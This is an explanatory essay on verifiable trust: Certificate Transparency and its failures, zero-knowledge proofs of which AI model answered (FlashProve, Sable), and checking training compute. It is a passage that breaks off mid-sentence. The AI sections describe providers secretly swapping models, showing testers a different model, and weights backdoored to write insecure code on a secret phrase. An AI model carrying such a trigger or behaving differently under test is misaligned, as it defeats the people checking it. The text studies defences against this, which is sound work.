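An AI developer could record the hash of a safety-test report on the Bitcoin blockchain for less than a dollar. With a Merkle tree, the same fee could cover a million reports. Anyone who later received a report could check that it existed by about the time the hash was recorded and that the developer hadn't altered it since.

The entry wouldn't show that the report was true, or even that the test took place. A dishonest developer could write two reports before running a test, one recording a pass and the other a failure, put both hashes on the ledger, and later reveal whichever was convenient. A regulator could prevent this by registering each test in advance and accepting only one entry for it, but would still need other evidence that the report was true.

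For this purpose, a developer may not need a distributed ledger. Payments need global agreement because Alice must not be able to spend the same coin with both Bob and Carol. Test reports don't conflict in this way, so a public log without miners or validators could date them and expose later changes.

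## Certificate authority failures and Certificate Transparency

Website certificates are recorded in public logs. Browser makers came to require this after an intruder took over a Dutch certificate authority in 2011 and the authority's own records couldn't show what the intruder had done.

When someone visits a secure website, the site sends the browser a certificate with the site's name and public key, signed by a certificate authority. The site then proves that it holds the matching secret key. An impostor with a false certificate for the same name passes both checks if he can also divert the visitor's traffic to his own computer. An internet provider can do this, and so can a government that controls one.

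### Why any one authority can endanger every website

Each browser accepts signatures from a list of certificate authorities. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues) points out that every authority on the list can certify any website, and can also authorise other companies to do so. Choosing a careful authority therefore does little to protect Google, because an attacker can try to get a certificate for google.com from a careless one.

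An attacker had to control three of the five servers to read the data shared among them, but here needs to control only one authority. Suppose a browser accepts 100 authorities, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken into in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, founded in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, issued certificates for ordinary websites and for Dutch government services. An outside firm regularly audited it and tested its defences. It kept its certificate servers in a highly secure room, but they were reachable over the company's network. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that one weak password gave access to all the servers.

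The intruder entered through public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), counted 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more. The certificates covered names such as Google, Facebook, Twitter and the CIA.

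DigiNotar noticed 128 of the certificates in a routine check on 19 July and revoked them. It found and revoked more over the next ten days and believed it had contained the break-in. But it had missed one valid for all of Google's subdomains. From 4 August, someone used this certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that tell browsers where to find a website. Fox-IT identified 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others it sampled belonged to proxies and similar services, which Iranians could have been using.

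The attack became public in late August, when a user in Iran posted on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities Google used for its own sites, a protection that most websites didn't have.

DigiNotar's records were little help to the investigators. They didn't include the serial number of the Google certificate. DigiNotar generally stored its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered some entries, so a log with no signs of intrusion didn't show that there had been none. DigiNotar also ran a service that browsers used to check whether a certificate was still valid, which normally returned "good" for unknown serial numbers. It therefore returned "good" for the false Google certificate until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August.

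The intruder could have made certificates identical to genuine ones except for the key, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency so that outsiders would no longer depend on an authority's own records. Suppose Alice runs example.com.

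1. Alice asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that she controls example.com and draws up a precertificate. This contains the details of the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several public logs. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to publish it within a fixed time. Chrome allows logs up to 24 hours.
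3. The authority copies these promises into the final certificate and gives it to Alice. Browsers that enforce the system won't open her site unless the certificate contains valid promises from enough logs. Chrome asks for two, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.
4. Each log adds the precertificate to its Merkle tree and signs the new root, along with the number of entries. The result is a signed tree head.
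5. Monitors, which are services that watch the logs, download the new entries. They check that the entries match the signed tree head and that the log hasn't changed or removed any old ones.
6. If a certificate for example.com appears that Alice didn't request, a monitor alerts her. She can ask the authority to revoke it and report the authority to the browser makers.

An inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that shows a certificate is in the tree, grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* lists 1,537,260,727 entries in a single log. That number is between 2<sup>30</sup> and 2<sup>31</sup>, so the proof needs at most 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 992 bytes. The entries themselves would take up about 2.4 terabytes, at the average size of 1,570 bytes that Kong and colleagues cite.

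### Finding bad certificates after the fact

Certificate Transparency detects bad certificates but doesn't prevent them. An authority can still certify an impostor, and the logs will accept the certificate because they don't check whether Alice asked for it. The impostor can use it as soon as the logs promise to publish it, which can be up to a day before they do. He can keep using it until somebody notices and browsers block it.

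Even so, the system would probably have helped in the DigiNotar case. The false Google certificate existed for 50 days before DigiNotar revoked it. Under today's rules, the intruder would have needed promises from at least two logs. Honest logs would have published the certificate by 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began, though Google would still have had to notice it.

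In 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that it had failed to notice unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a server that millions of devices use to look up where websites are. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued the certificates, twelve in all, between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and entered the wrong address.

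Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, but nobody alerted Cloudflare until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare runs logs and sells a service that warns customers about unauthorised certificates, but its own alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. The company also had so many legitimate certificates that its staff couldn't review every alert, and it had switched alerts off for some of its domains. Outsiders reported the problem twice through Cloudflare's official channel, but staff misjudged both reports. The team eventually learned of the problem from a public mailing list.

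Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software didn't accept Fina by default, though Microsoft's did. Fina says it destroyed the secret keys, but Cloudflare can't verify this. Cloudflare considers the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up addresses don't require logged certificates, so these certificates could have worked in them even if Fina had logged none of them.

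### Browsers check a promise

A certificate may never reach the logs, even if it carries valid promises that they will add it. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who has worked on internet standards, made this criticism in Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023). Browsers were originally meant to accept only certificates that were already in a log. But authorities issue certificates within seconds, and if they had to wait for a log that updated once a day, a new website would wait 12 hours on average. The designers therefore let browsers accept a certificate with a promise that it would be logged later.

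If a dishonest authority colludes with two dishonest logs, the logs can sign promises for a false certificate and never publish it. The victim's browser accepts the certificate, and the website's owner has no way to find out. Kong and colleagues add that the authority chooses which approved logs to use, so a dishonest authority can choose dishonest ones.

The browser could request an inclusion proof from the log later, but the request would reveal to the log which website the user had visited. A later check also wouldn't protect the user during the visit, because colluders can always date a false certificate so that it seems too recent to be in the tree.

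Rescorla concluded that the promises work as countersignatures. They show that the logs have seen a certificate, but users still have to trust the logs to publish it. He argued that the Merkle trees add a lot of complexity for little benefit. In 2023 a single flipped bit in one entry led Chrome to stop using a log, and another log missed its deadline for publishing thousands of certificates during an outage.

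Emily Stark, who works on Chrome, and Ryan Hurst, formerly of Google, replied that Chrome does check whether logs keep their promises. For a small sample of connections, Chrome asks Google whether it has seen the certificate's promises in the logs. Each query matches many certificates, so Google can't tell which site the user visited. If Google should know about the promise but doesn't, Chrome sends it the certificate and the site's name. For users who choose stronger protection, Chrome sends these details for every sampled connection. It doesn't check at all for users who have switched off its Safe Browsing feature.

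Rescorla's article originally said that the system had more or less given up on public verifiability. He revised it to say that the system provides "fairly limited public verifiability", but he still objected that the check comes after the user has accepted the certificate, and that it makes Google the guarantor. A powerful attacker could also block the browser's report.

Sampling is much better at catching mass surveillance than targeted attacks. Suppose Chrome checks 1 connection in 10,000. If an attacker uses an unpublished certificate for 300,000 connections, Chrome will check about 30 of them and almost certainly catch him. If he uses it for ten connections, the chance of catching him is about 1 in 1,000.

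Chrome's users already depend on Google for their browser, its updates and its list of authorities, so relying on it for these checks adds little new risk. Users of other browsers benefit if Google catches a bad log, but they depend on a company they may not have chosen. Kong and colleagues report that Safari makes no such checks.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log can also keep two trees, one with the false certificate and one without. It shows the first only to the victim and the second to monitors. Both trees have valid signatures, and an inclusion proof won't help the victim, because the certificate is in the tree he sees.

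Comparing the victim's signed tree head with a monitor's exposes the log, since two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that its operator cheated. The designers therefore expected browsers to pass signed tree heads to one another, which they called gossip. But browsers have no natural way to find and contact each other. The IETF, which sets internet standards, worked on a complicated method and then abandoned it, and Rescorla knew of no browser that had ever used a gossip method. Apple's iMessage does use gossip for its own log of users' keys, which is easier because its users' devices already exchange messages.

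Witnesses are an alternative to gossip. A witness is an independent server that stores the last root it signed for each log, and signs a new one only if the new tree contains the old one unchanged. It can check this without storing the log. Suppose a log held documents A, B, C and D yesterday and has since added E, F, G and H. Its new root is the hash of yesterday's root combined with the hash of the subtree that holds the new documents. The log sends the witness the subtree's hash. The witness combines the root it stored with this hash, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

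A browser can then require signatures from, say, three witnesses out of five. As in a voting-based ledger, two conflicting roots could both be accepted only if at least one witness signed both. If the browser accepts a signature from any one of the five, a dishonest log could show a different tree to each witness, and monitors would have to compare all five trees.

The software also has to count logs correctly. In July 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) described a flaw in sigstore-go, a code library for checking who signed a piece of software. Developers could set it to require evidence from more than one log, in case an attacker took over one of them. But it counted pieces of evidence instead of logs, so one compromised log could supply several and meet the requirement alone. The advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* notes that Cosign, a related tool, was unaffected because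 it asks for only one log, which means its users never had this extra protection.

### CTng

Kong and colleagues presented a redesign called CTng in February 2026. It replaces the promise with an inclusion proof and makes monitors responsible for ensuring that everyone sees the same tree.

In each period, every log builds a new tree of recent certificates and sends it to all the monitors. The monitors forward the tree's root to one another and wait long enough for any conflicting root to arrive. If none does, they check the entries and jointly sign the root. If a log has signed two different roots, the monitors publish both as evidence against it. Browsers download the jointly signed roots in advance, so they can check a certificate's inclusion proof without contacting anyone or revealing which site the user is visiting.

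The researchers tested a network of 32 monitors that tolerates 8 faulty ones. A root needs 9 signatures, so at least one comes from an honest monitor. This requirement alone wouldn't prevent a split view, because two separate groups of 9 monitors could sign different roots. The waiting period prevents it, but only if messages between honest monitors arrive within a known time. With those settings, all the honest monitors had the signed roots within 67 seconds, or 35 with a more efficient way of distributing the data.

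CTng still works if every authority and all but one of the logs are dishonest, but website owners would wait longer for certificates. With ten-minute periods, a new certificate could take just over 20 minutes to become usable. The tests used virtual machines and synthetic certificates, so CTng may be slower on the real internet.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browser makers are adopting a different redesign, mainly because of quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that websites use today, and the quantum-resistant replacements are much bigger. Let's Encrypt explains that a typical secure connection starts with five signatures and two public keys. With ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements, each signature takes 2,420 bytes and each key 1,312 bytes, for a total of about 14.7 kilobytes per connection. At that size, some connections fail and the rest slow down.

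Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft internet standard, reverse the usual order. An authority now signs a certificate and has it logged separately. Under the new design, it issues a certificate by logging it:

1. The authority checks that Alice controls example.com and adds an entry for her to its own public log.
2. It signs the root of a tree that contains her entry and many others. This signature certifies every entry in the tree.
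3. Independent cosigners check that the authority has only added to its log, and sign the root too. Some are simple witnesses, while others, called mirrors, also keep a full copy.
4. Alice's certificate consists of her details, an inclusion proof and the signatures on the root.

Browsers can also receive the signed roots in advance with their regular updates. Alice's site then only has to send the inclusion proof, without any signatures on the certificate. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial by Cloudflare and Google with 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome. The median connection took 105 milliseconds to set up, compared with 116 for ordinary certificates.

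This design answers part of Rescorla's criticism, because a browser checks that a certificate is in a tree before accepting it. Google's *What are Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs)?* goes further and says that an authority can't issue a certificate without publishing it, which is true only if enough of the cosigners are honest. If the browser requires a mirror's signature, an honest mirror will have a copy that monitors can read. If it requires only witnesses' signatures, an authority could refuse to show an entry. Monitors would then know the entry's position in the tree but not its contents, and browsers could block it by its number.

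The authority can also still certify an impostor, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, so website owners have to keep watching the logs. Browser makers will decide which cosigners count, and Rescorla considered the trust arrangements essentially the same as today's. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's rules call for three cosignatures and a validity period of seven days. A shorter validity period limits how long an attacker can use an undetected false certificate.

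Let's Encrypt plans to issue these certificates to the public in 2027. Cloudflare announced its own authority in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). It has applied to four of the programmes that decide which authorities to accept, according to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). Cloudflare will then run an authority as well as logs and a monitor. Google also has several of these roles and makes the most popular browser. Browser makers will therefore have to check that an authority's cosigners belong to other companies.

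### How browser makers enforce the rules

Browsers do some of the enforcement automatically. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring company, found in December 2025 that 16 authorities were issuing certificates without enough valid promises from logs that all the main browsers recognised. Most had used logs that weren't ready. As a result, some or all of the main browsers showed an error page instead of the website, according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025).

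For other violations, an authority must publish an incident report and answer questions from the public. If it responds badly or keeps making the same mistake, browser makers may remove it from their lists. Its certificates then stop working for most of the public, and few website owners will buy from it. In 2015 Google discovered through the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued unauthorised certificates for google.com. Further problems emerged, and in 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

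Removal also hurts websites that did nothing wrong, since they have to replace their certificates, so browser makers usually give notice. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published by Google on 3 December, announced that Chrome would stop accepting authorities' keys of a common type called P-256 from 15 March 2027. Affected websites have just over three months to get new certificates, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Google acted because replacing older cryptography was becoming more urgent, not to punish anyone, but the announcement shows how much power it has.

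A browser maker can't use this power freely, because people will switch browsers if too many websites stop working. Rescorla compares Google's original plan to make logging compulsory to a game of chicken with the certificate authorities. Google first had to persuade enough authorities to take part, which is one reason it accepted promises that certificates would be logged instead of proof that they had been.

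Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes that continuous public monitoring could eventually replace the annual audits that authorities now pay for. Monitors can see every logged certificate, whereas an auditor typically examines a sample. But monitors can't see a weak password or a poorly protected server, both of which DigiNotar had, until someone exploits it.

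### Four conditions for auditable trust

Certificate Transparency leaves authorities in place and makes their actions open to inspection. This works under four conditions.

Logging has to be complete. Browsers encourage this by rejecting unlogged certificates, so an authority gains nothing by leaving one out. A log of AI models or policies would need a similar incentive, or developers could omit whatever they wanted to hide.

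Everyone has to see the same log. Otherwise a dishonest operator can show inspectors a clean copy, and each inspector's checks will succeed.

To catch a false certificate, someone has to check the logs and know which entries are wrong. Website owners have a strong reason to check, and they know which certificates they requested. But Ayer's database of all the logs takes up 51 terabytes, so most owners depend on a monitoring service to search them. If the service misses or conceals a false certificate, the owner may never know, though using more than one service reduces this risk.

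Finally, someone has to be able to punish an authority that misbehaves. Browser makers can, because they control which authorities their software accepts. Kong and colleagues warn that a recent European Union law, eIDAS 2, weakens this control. The law requires browsers to accept government-approved authorities and limits browser makers' ability to remove unsafe ones. Monitors could still expose a false certificate from such an authority, but browsers might still have to accept the authority.

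## Proving which AI model produced an answer

A certificate shows a customer that she has reached an AI company's server, but not which model answers her. The company, or a routing service that passes her request along, could save money by substituting a cheaper model. An attacker with access to the server could alter the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that she can't reliably tell from the text whether any of this has happened, even if the replies are good.

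A substitution can also be partial. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a provider could keep the advertised model but store its weights less precisely, skip some of its layers, drop the start of a long conversation, tell it to reason less, or reuse a stored answer to a similar question.

A company could also give a safety institute one model to test and serve the public another, and the institute would have no way to find out (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

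The provider can publish a commitment to its model weights and then use a zkSNARK to prove that those weights produced a particular answer. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and learns nothing about the weights.

### How FlashProve works

In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions, including EPFL and MIT, released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a very large model. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta that anyone can download. The prover ran on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor.

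1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
2. The provider answers requests and keeps a record of the tokens.
3. Later, it proves the requests in batches. A batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each takes a little under four minutes, or about 110 tokens per second.
4. The customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, and an 18.78 MB proof for each request. An ordinary processor checks a proof in about 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one.

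Each proof reveals a small part of the disguised weights, so the provider can't use the same commitment indefinitely. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the limit at 688,127 batches, after which the provider has to make a new commitment.

Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Song specifies that the baseline is the time the model needs to read existing text. Writing new text takes longer per token, so the ratio would be lower for long replies. Even so, a provider that proved every answer would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one serving customers.

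### What one proof covers

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words. That is too short for a long document or most work by AI agents.

FlashProve also proves a modified version of the model. Like most proof systems for AI, it replaces the model's usual floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Solberg reports that the two versions' first choice for the next token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the 6.8% rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token answer from the original model would match the whole-number version's choice at every token less than once in 1,000 times. A provider that wants exact proofs has to serve the whole-number version.

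A model gives every possible next token a score. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, but most services pick at random, favouring tokens with high scores. FlashProve doesn't check random choices. By default, each proof checks a single token, the greedy choice that follows the text in the window. The speed of 110 tokens per second includes all the text the model reads, so checking a 200-token reply this way would take 200 proofs, or about half an hour on an H100 at the batch rate. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. If a provider cut a reply short, the proof would still be valid for the shorter reply.

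Solberg built a rival system, Sable, whose proofs cover more, including every token of the reply, the rule for when to stop, and random choices based on a number that the provider can't pick. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but it doesn't hide the weights, which would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it is meant for open-weight models and for auditors. It also uses whole numbers, and its first choice differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions in one test. Many of these choices are between near-equivalent words, so the differences matter less than that figure suggests. Sable's whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

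### Three versions of the same protocol

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the key guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs.

Those guarantees apply to the protocol as the team wrote it in Lean. The technical paper and the running code are separate versions of the protocol, and Anthropic warns that the three may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check that they mean what the paper says.

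FlashProve has two verifiers. The one in Lean is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The one in C++ is fast, and it gave the same answers as the Lean verifier on every test proof. This is good evidence that it works on ordinary proofs, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof that nobody had tested, so a cautious customer could run the slow verifier as well.

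The prover has no formal guarantees. A mistake in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the weights, because the prover has to add the random numbers that hide them. The provider therefore bears most of this risk. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

### Earlier systems and the sources of cost

Researchers first proved the results of small image-recognition networks. ZKML (2024) converted trained models into equations for a general-purpose proof system. That year, zkLLM used sumcheck for the large multiplications in a language model and lookup tables for the other steps. Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in a system whose proofs stay the same size regardless of the model's size. The only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to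 Constantin, while FlashProve takes about 9 seconds.

| System | Model size | Tokens per proof | Proving time per 1,000 tokens | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 6.5 minutes | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 23 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 1,024 | 9 seconds | 19 MB | Yes |

Each system ran on one graphics processor, but the processors differed, so the times are only a rough guide.

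Part of the improvement comes from using smaller numbers. zkLLM calculates with numbers of about 256 bits, FlashProve with 64 and Sable with 31. But with small numbers, sums can wrap around, as when 99 stood for −2 in the incident count. Solberg had to prove that no step in Sable can exceed the limit, because a provider could otherwise change the computation and still pass the check. Both newer systems also commit with Merkle trees, which is one reason their proofs are much larger than zkLLM's.

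FlashProve also benefits because Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Maverick uses about 17 billion, and the prover's work depends mainly on those.

Batching helps because requests can share the work of proving things about the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of 17 tokens per second for a single request, or about 59 seconds. A batch of 24 takes about 221 seconds. These times are consistent with 52 seconds of shared work and 7 seconds for each request. Xia and colleagues found the same pattern in proofs of fine-tuning. The work of opening the commitment to the weights stayed nearly constant as the text grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work for the intermediate values kept rising.

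The work of handling those intermediate values is the hardest to reduce. For one 16,384-token text, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion values (37 million per token). That is too many to fit in the computer's memory at once, so Sable works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values instead of storing them. The model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work for these comparisons. At 16,384 tokens, they make up about half of the total work.

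### How close the proofs are to everyday use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), published in September 2026, two months before FlashProve, reviewed twenty ways to govern AI systems in use. Its scale separates mechanisms that only need integration or scaling up, which might take two or three years, from those that still lack key components and need roughly five to ten years of research. Proofs of inference for the largest models clearly belonged in the second group at the time, when the best proof for a 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

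FlashProve largely removes the objection about speed, at least for short texts. But no system in the table combines secret weights, long texts and randomly chosen tokens, all three of which an ordinary chatbot would need. Progress since 2024 has been so fast that five years looks pessimistic. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, whose group works on such proofs, and calls real-time proofs for the leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

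### Checking a random sample

A customer doesn't need a proof of every answer to catch a provider that regularly cheats. Suppose the provider uses a cheaper model for a fraction f of its answers, and an auditor checks k answers chosen at random. Each check misses the cheating with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>.

If the provider cheats on 1% of answers, 300 checks catch it with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. With 100 checks the probability is 63%. If it cheats on only 0.1% of answers, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

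The number of checks needed barely depends on the number of answers, so 300 is enough whether a service gives a hundred thousand answers a day or a hundred million. One H100 would take about 46 minutes to generate 300 proofs of 1,024 tokens each at FlashProve's batch rate.

The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check, or it could use the right model only for those. The provider should therefore sign every answer when sending it, and the auditor should afterwards choose which to check from the answers to real customers' requests. The auditor also has to count a missing proof as a failure.

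Like Chrome's spot checks of certificates, random checks catch frequent cheating much better than a rare, targeted attack. A provider has to cheat often to save much money, but if an attacker alters one important answer out of a million, 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of finding it.

### Rerunning the model

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again on the sampled questions, which takes about as much computation as answering them the first time. But the auditor also needs any hidden instructions the provider gave the model and the random numbers used to choose its tokens. Song points out that customers of a company with secret weights never have these. The company would have to give an auditor access.

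Even an honest provider may get a different answer when it runs the same model on the same prompt again, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many requests a chip is handling at once. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change too.

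The detection formula assumes that honest answers always pass, so it is less reliable when some fail. Suppose 2% of honest answers don't match when the auditor reruns them. In 300 checks, an honest provider would have about 6 mismatches, and one that cheats on 1% of its answers would have about 9. Chance alone often produces a difference of 3. The auditor would need about 2,700 checks to tell the two providers apart with 95% reliability.

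The auditor can reduce false alarms by allowing small differences. TOPLOC, for example, records a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, and an auditor who has the weights reruns the model and checks that the fingerprints roughly match. But any tolerance also lets a provider get away with some cheating. Song tested how much computation a provider could skip by ignoring the least relevant parts of a conversation while keeping the results within rounding error. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the provider could skip 12–15% for conversations of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for conversations of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. These are upper limits, because the test assumed that the provider knew exactly which parts to ignore.

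Song's own design, FlashProve-Next, combines sampling, tolerance and zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its normal floating-point model, commits to the intermediate values, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error. Hashing chooses the pieces, as in other Fiat–Shamir proofs, so a cheating provider can retry in private, and Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. If half the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2<sup>105</sup>, so the chance that any of the 2<sup>64</sup> attempts succeeds is less than one in a trillion. The design needs three such sets, or 315 samples.

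With these settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. Song argues that most realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, affects nearly all of the computation for an answer.

### Two operators and a referee

If two operators have the same weights, a customer can send her question to both and accept the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee can find out which is wrong without running the whole model.

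Suppose the computation has a million steps, and each operator has committed to its intermediate results with a Merkle tree. The referee compares the results at step 500,000. If they match, the first disagreement comes later, and if they don't, it came at or before that step. Repeating this halving about 20 times finds the first step on which the operators disagree, and the referee then reruns only that step.

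Verde is one such system. Using two operators costs about twice as much as using one, far less than using FlashProve, and the customer needs only one operator to be honest. But both operators must do exactly the same arithmetic, or rounding differences will cause disputes even when both are honest. They can ensure this by using whole numbers or by fixing the order of every addition.

If the operators collude, or one attacker controls both, they can agree on a false answer and no dispute will reach the referee. The method suits open-weight models, which many companies already run. A developer with secret weights would have to share them with a second operator it trusts not to leak them, and customers would have to believe the two were independent.

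### What the customer no longer has to take on trust

With a valid proof, the customer no longer has to take the provider's word for which weights produced the part of the answer the proof covers. She still needs to know what the commitment stands for. A safety institute could ask for proofs during its tests and publish the commitment it checked them against, so that customers could compare it with the one they were given. The provider might give the institute one commitment and customers another, so the institute and customers should all get the commitment from a public log that shows everyone the same entries.

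The same weights can also behave very differently under different hidden instructions. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a test might answer them if the provider changes its instructions afterwards. FlashProve-Next therefore commits to the hidden instructions along with the weights.

None of these methods checks whether the answer is right. If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can still prove that the model gave that answer. If someone trained the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, that behaviour is part of the committed weights, so the insecure code will come with a valid proof.

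## Checking AI training and computing power under a law or treaty

A proof that certain weights produced an answer does not show how the developer trained them, and some laws depend on how much computation the training used. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

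Both rules relied on developers to report their own totals. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that regulators have no technical way to check these totals. A common estimate of the total is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If Meta had claimed 4 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the EU's threshold, and nobody could have disproved the claim from the weights alone.

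A national regulator can demand records, question employees and impose fines, but a government has none of these powers over a rival state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, argues that states often won't limit themselves unless they can tell whether others are doing the same. For example, states didn't agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to check compliance, which took decades.

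### Shavit's proposal

The idea of checking training through the chips goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep the data, settings and intermediate weights of each training run, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run and confirm that it produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory to stop anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster.

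Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs but judged that they couldn't efficiently handle long training runs for models with billions of parameters. Later researchers have kept most of the plan and looked for other ways to record and check the evidence.

### What a proof of training must cover

For example, a model might have a single weight, w, and predict y as w × x. It starts with w = 2. In the first training example, x is 3 and y is 9, so the model predicts 6, which is 3 too low. The training program multiplies this error by x and by a step size of 0.1, then adds the result, 0.9, to the weight. In the second example, x is 1 and y is 4. The model now predicts 2.9, which is 1.1 too low, so the weight rises by 0.11 to its final value of 3.01.

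To prove this run, the developer has to commit to both examples, their order, the starting weight and the final weight, and show that each update follows from the one before. Leaving out any part creates a loophole. If nobody checks the starting weight, the developer can begin with a model it has already trained in secret and report only the last stretch of training. If the proof skips an update, the developer can insert extra training there. If the final weight doesn't match the model in use, the proof is about a different model.

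A large model has hundreds of billions of weights and may go through a million updates. Each update takes more computation than producing an answer, because the program also has to go backwards through the model to calculate how every weight contributed to the error.

Existing prototypes prove far smaller computations. Kaizen (2024) needs about 15 minutes to prove one update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. VeriLoRA (2026) handles language models, but only a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text, proving one update took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the update itself. VeriLoRA's developers reported a thousandfold slowdown. At 253 seconds per update, one graphics processor would need eight years to prove a million updates.

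### Proving random parts of a large run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, so a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The estimate assumed that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture. Most proof systems also use whole-number arithmetic, which may be acceptable for checking a chatbot's answer, but a regulator checking a training run wants evidence of what the chips actually did.

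Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only randomly chosen parts of the run, using equations that reproduce the chips' own rounding:

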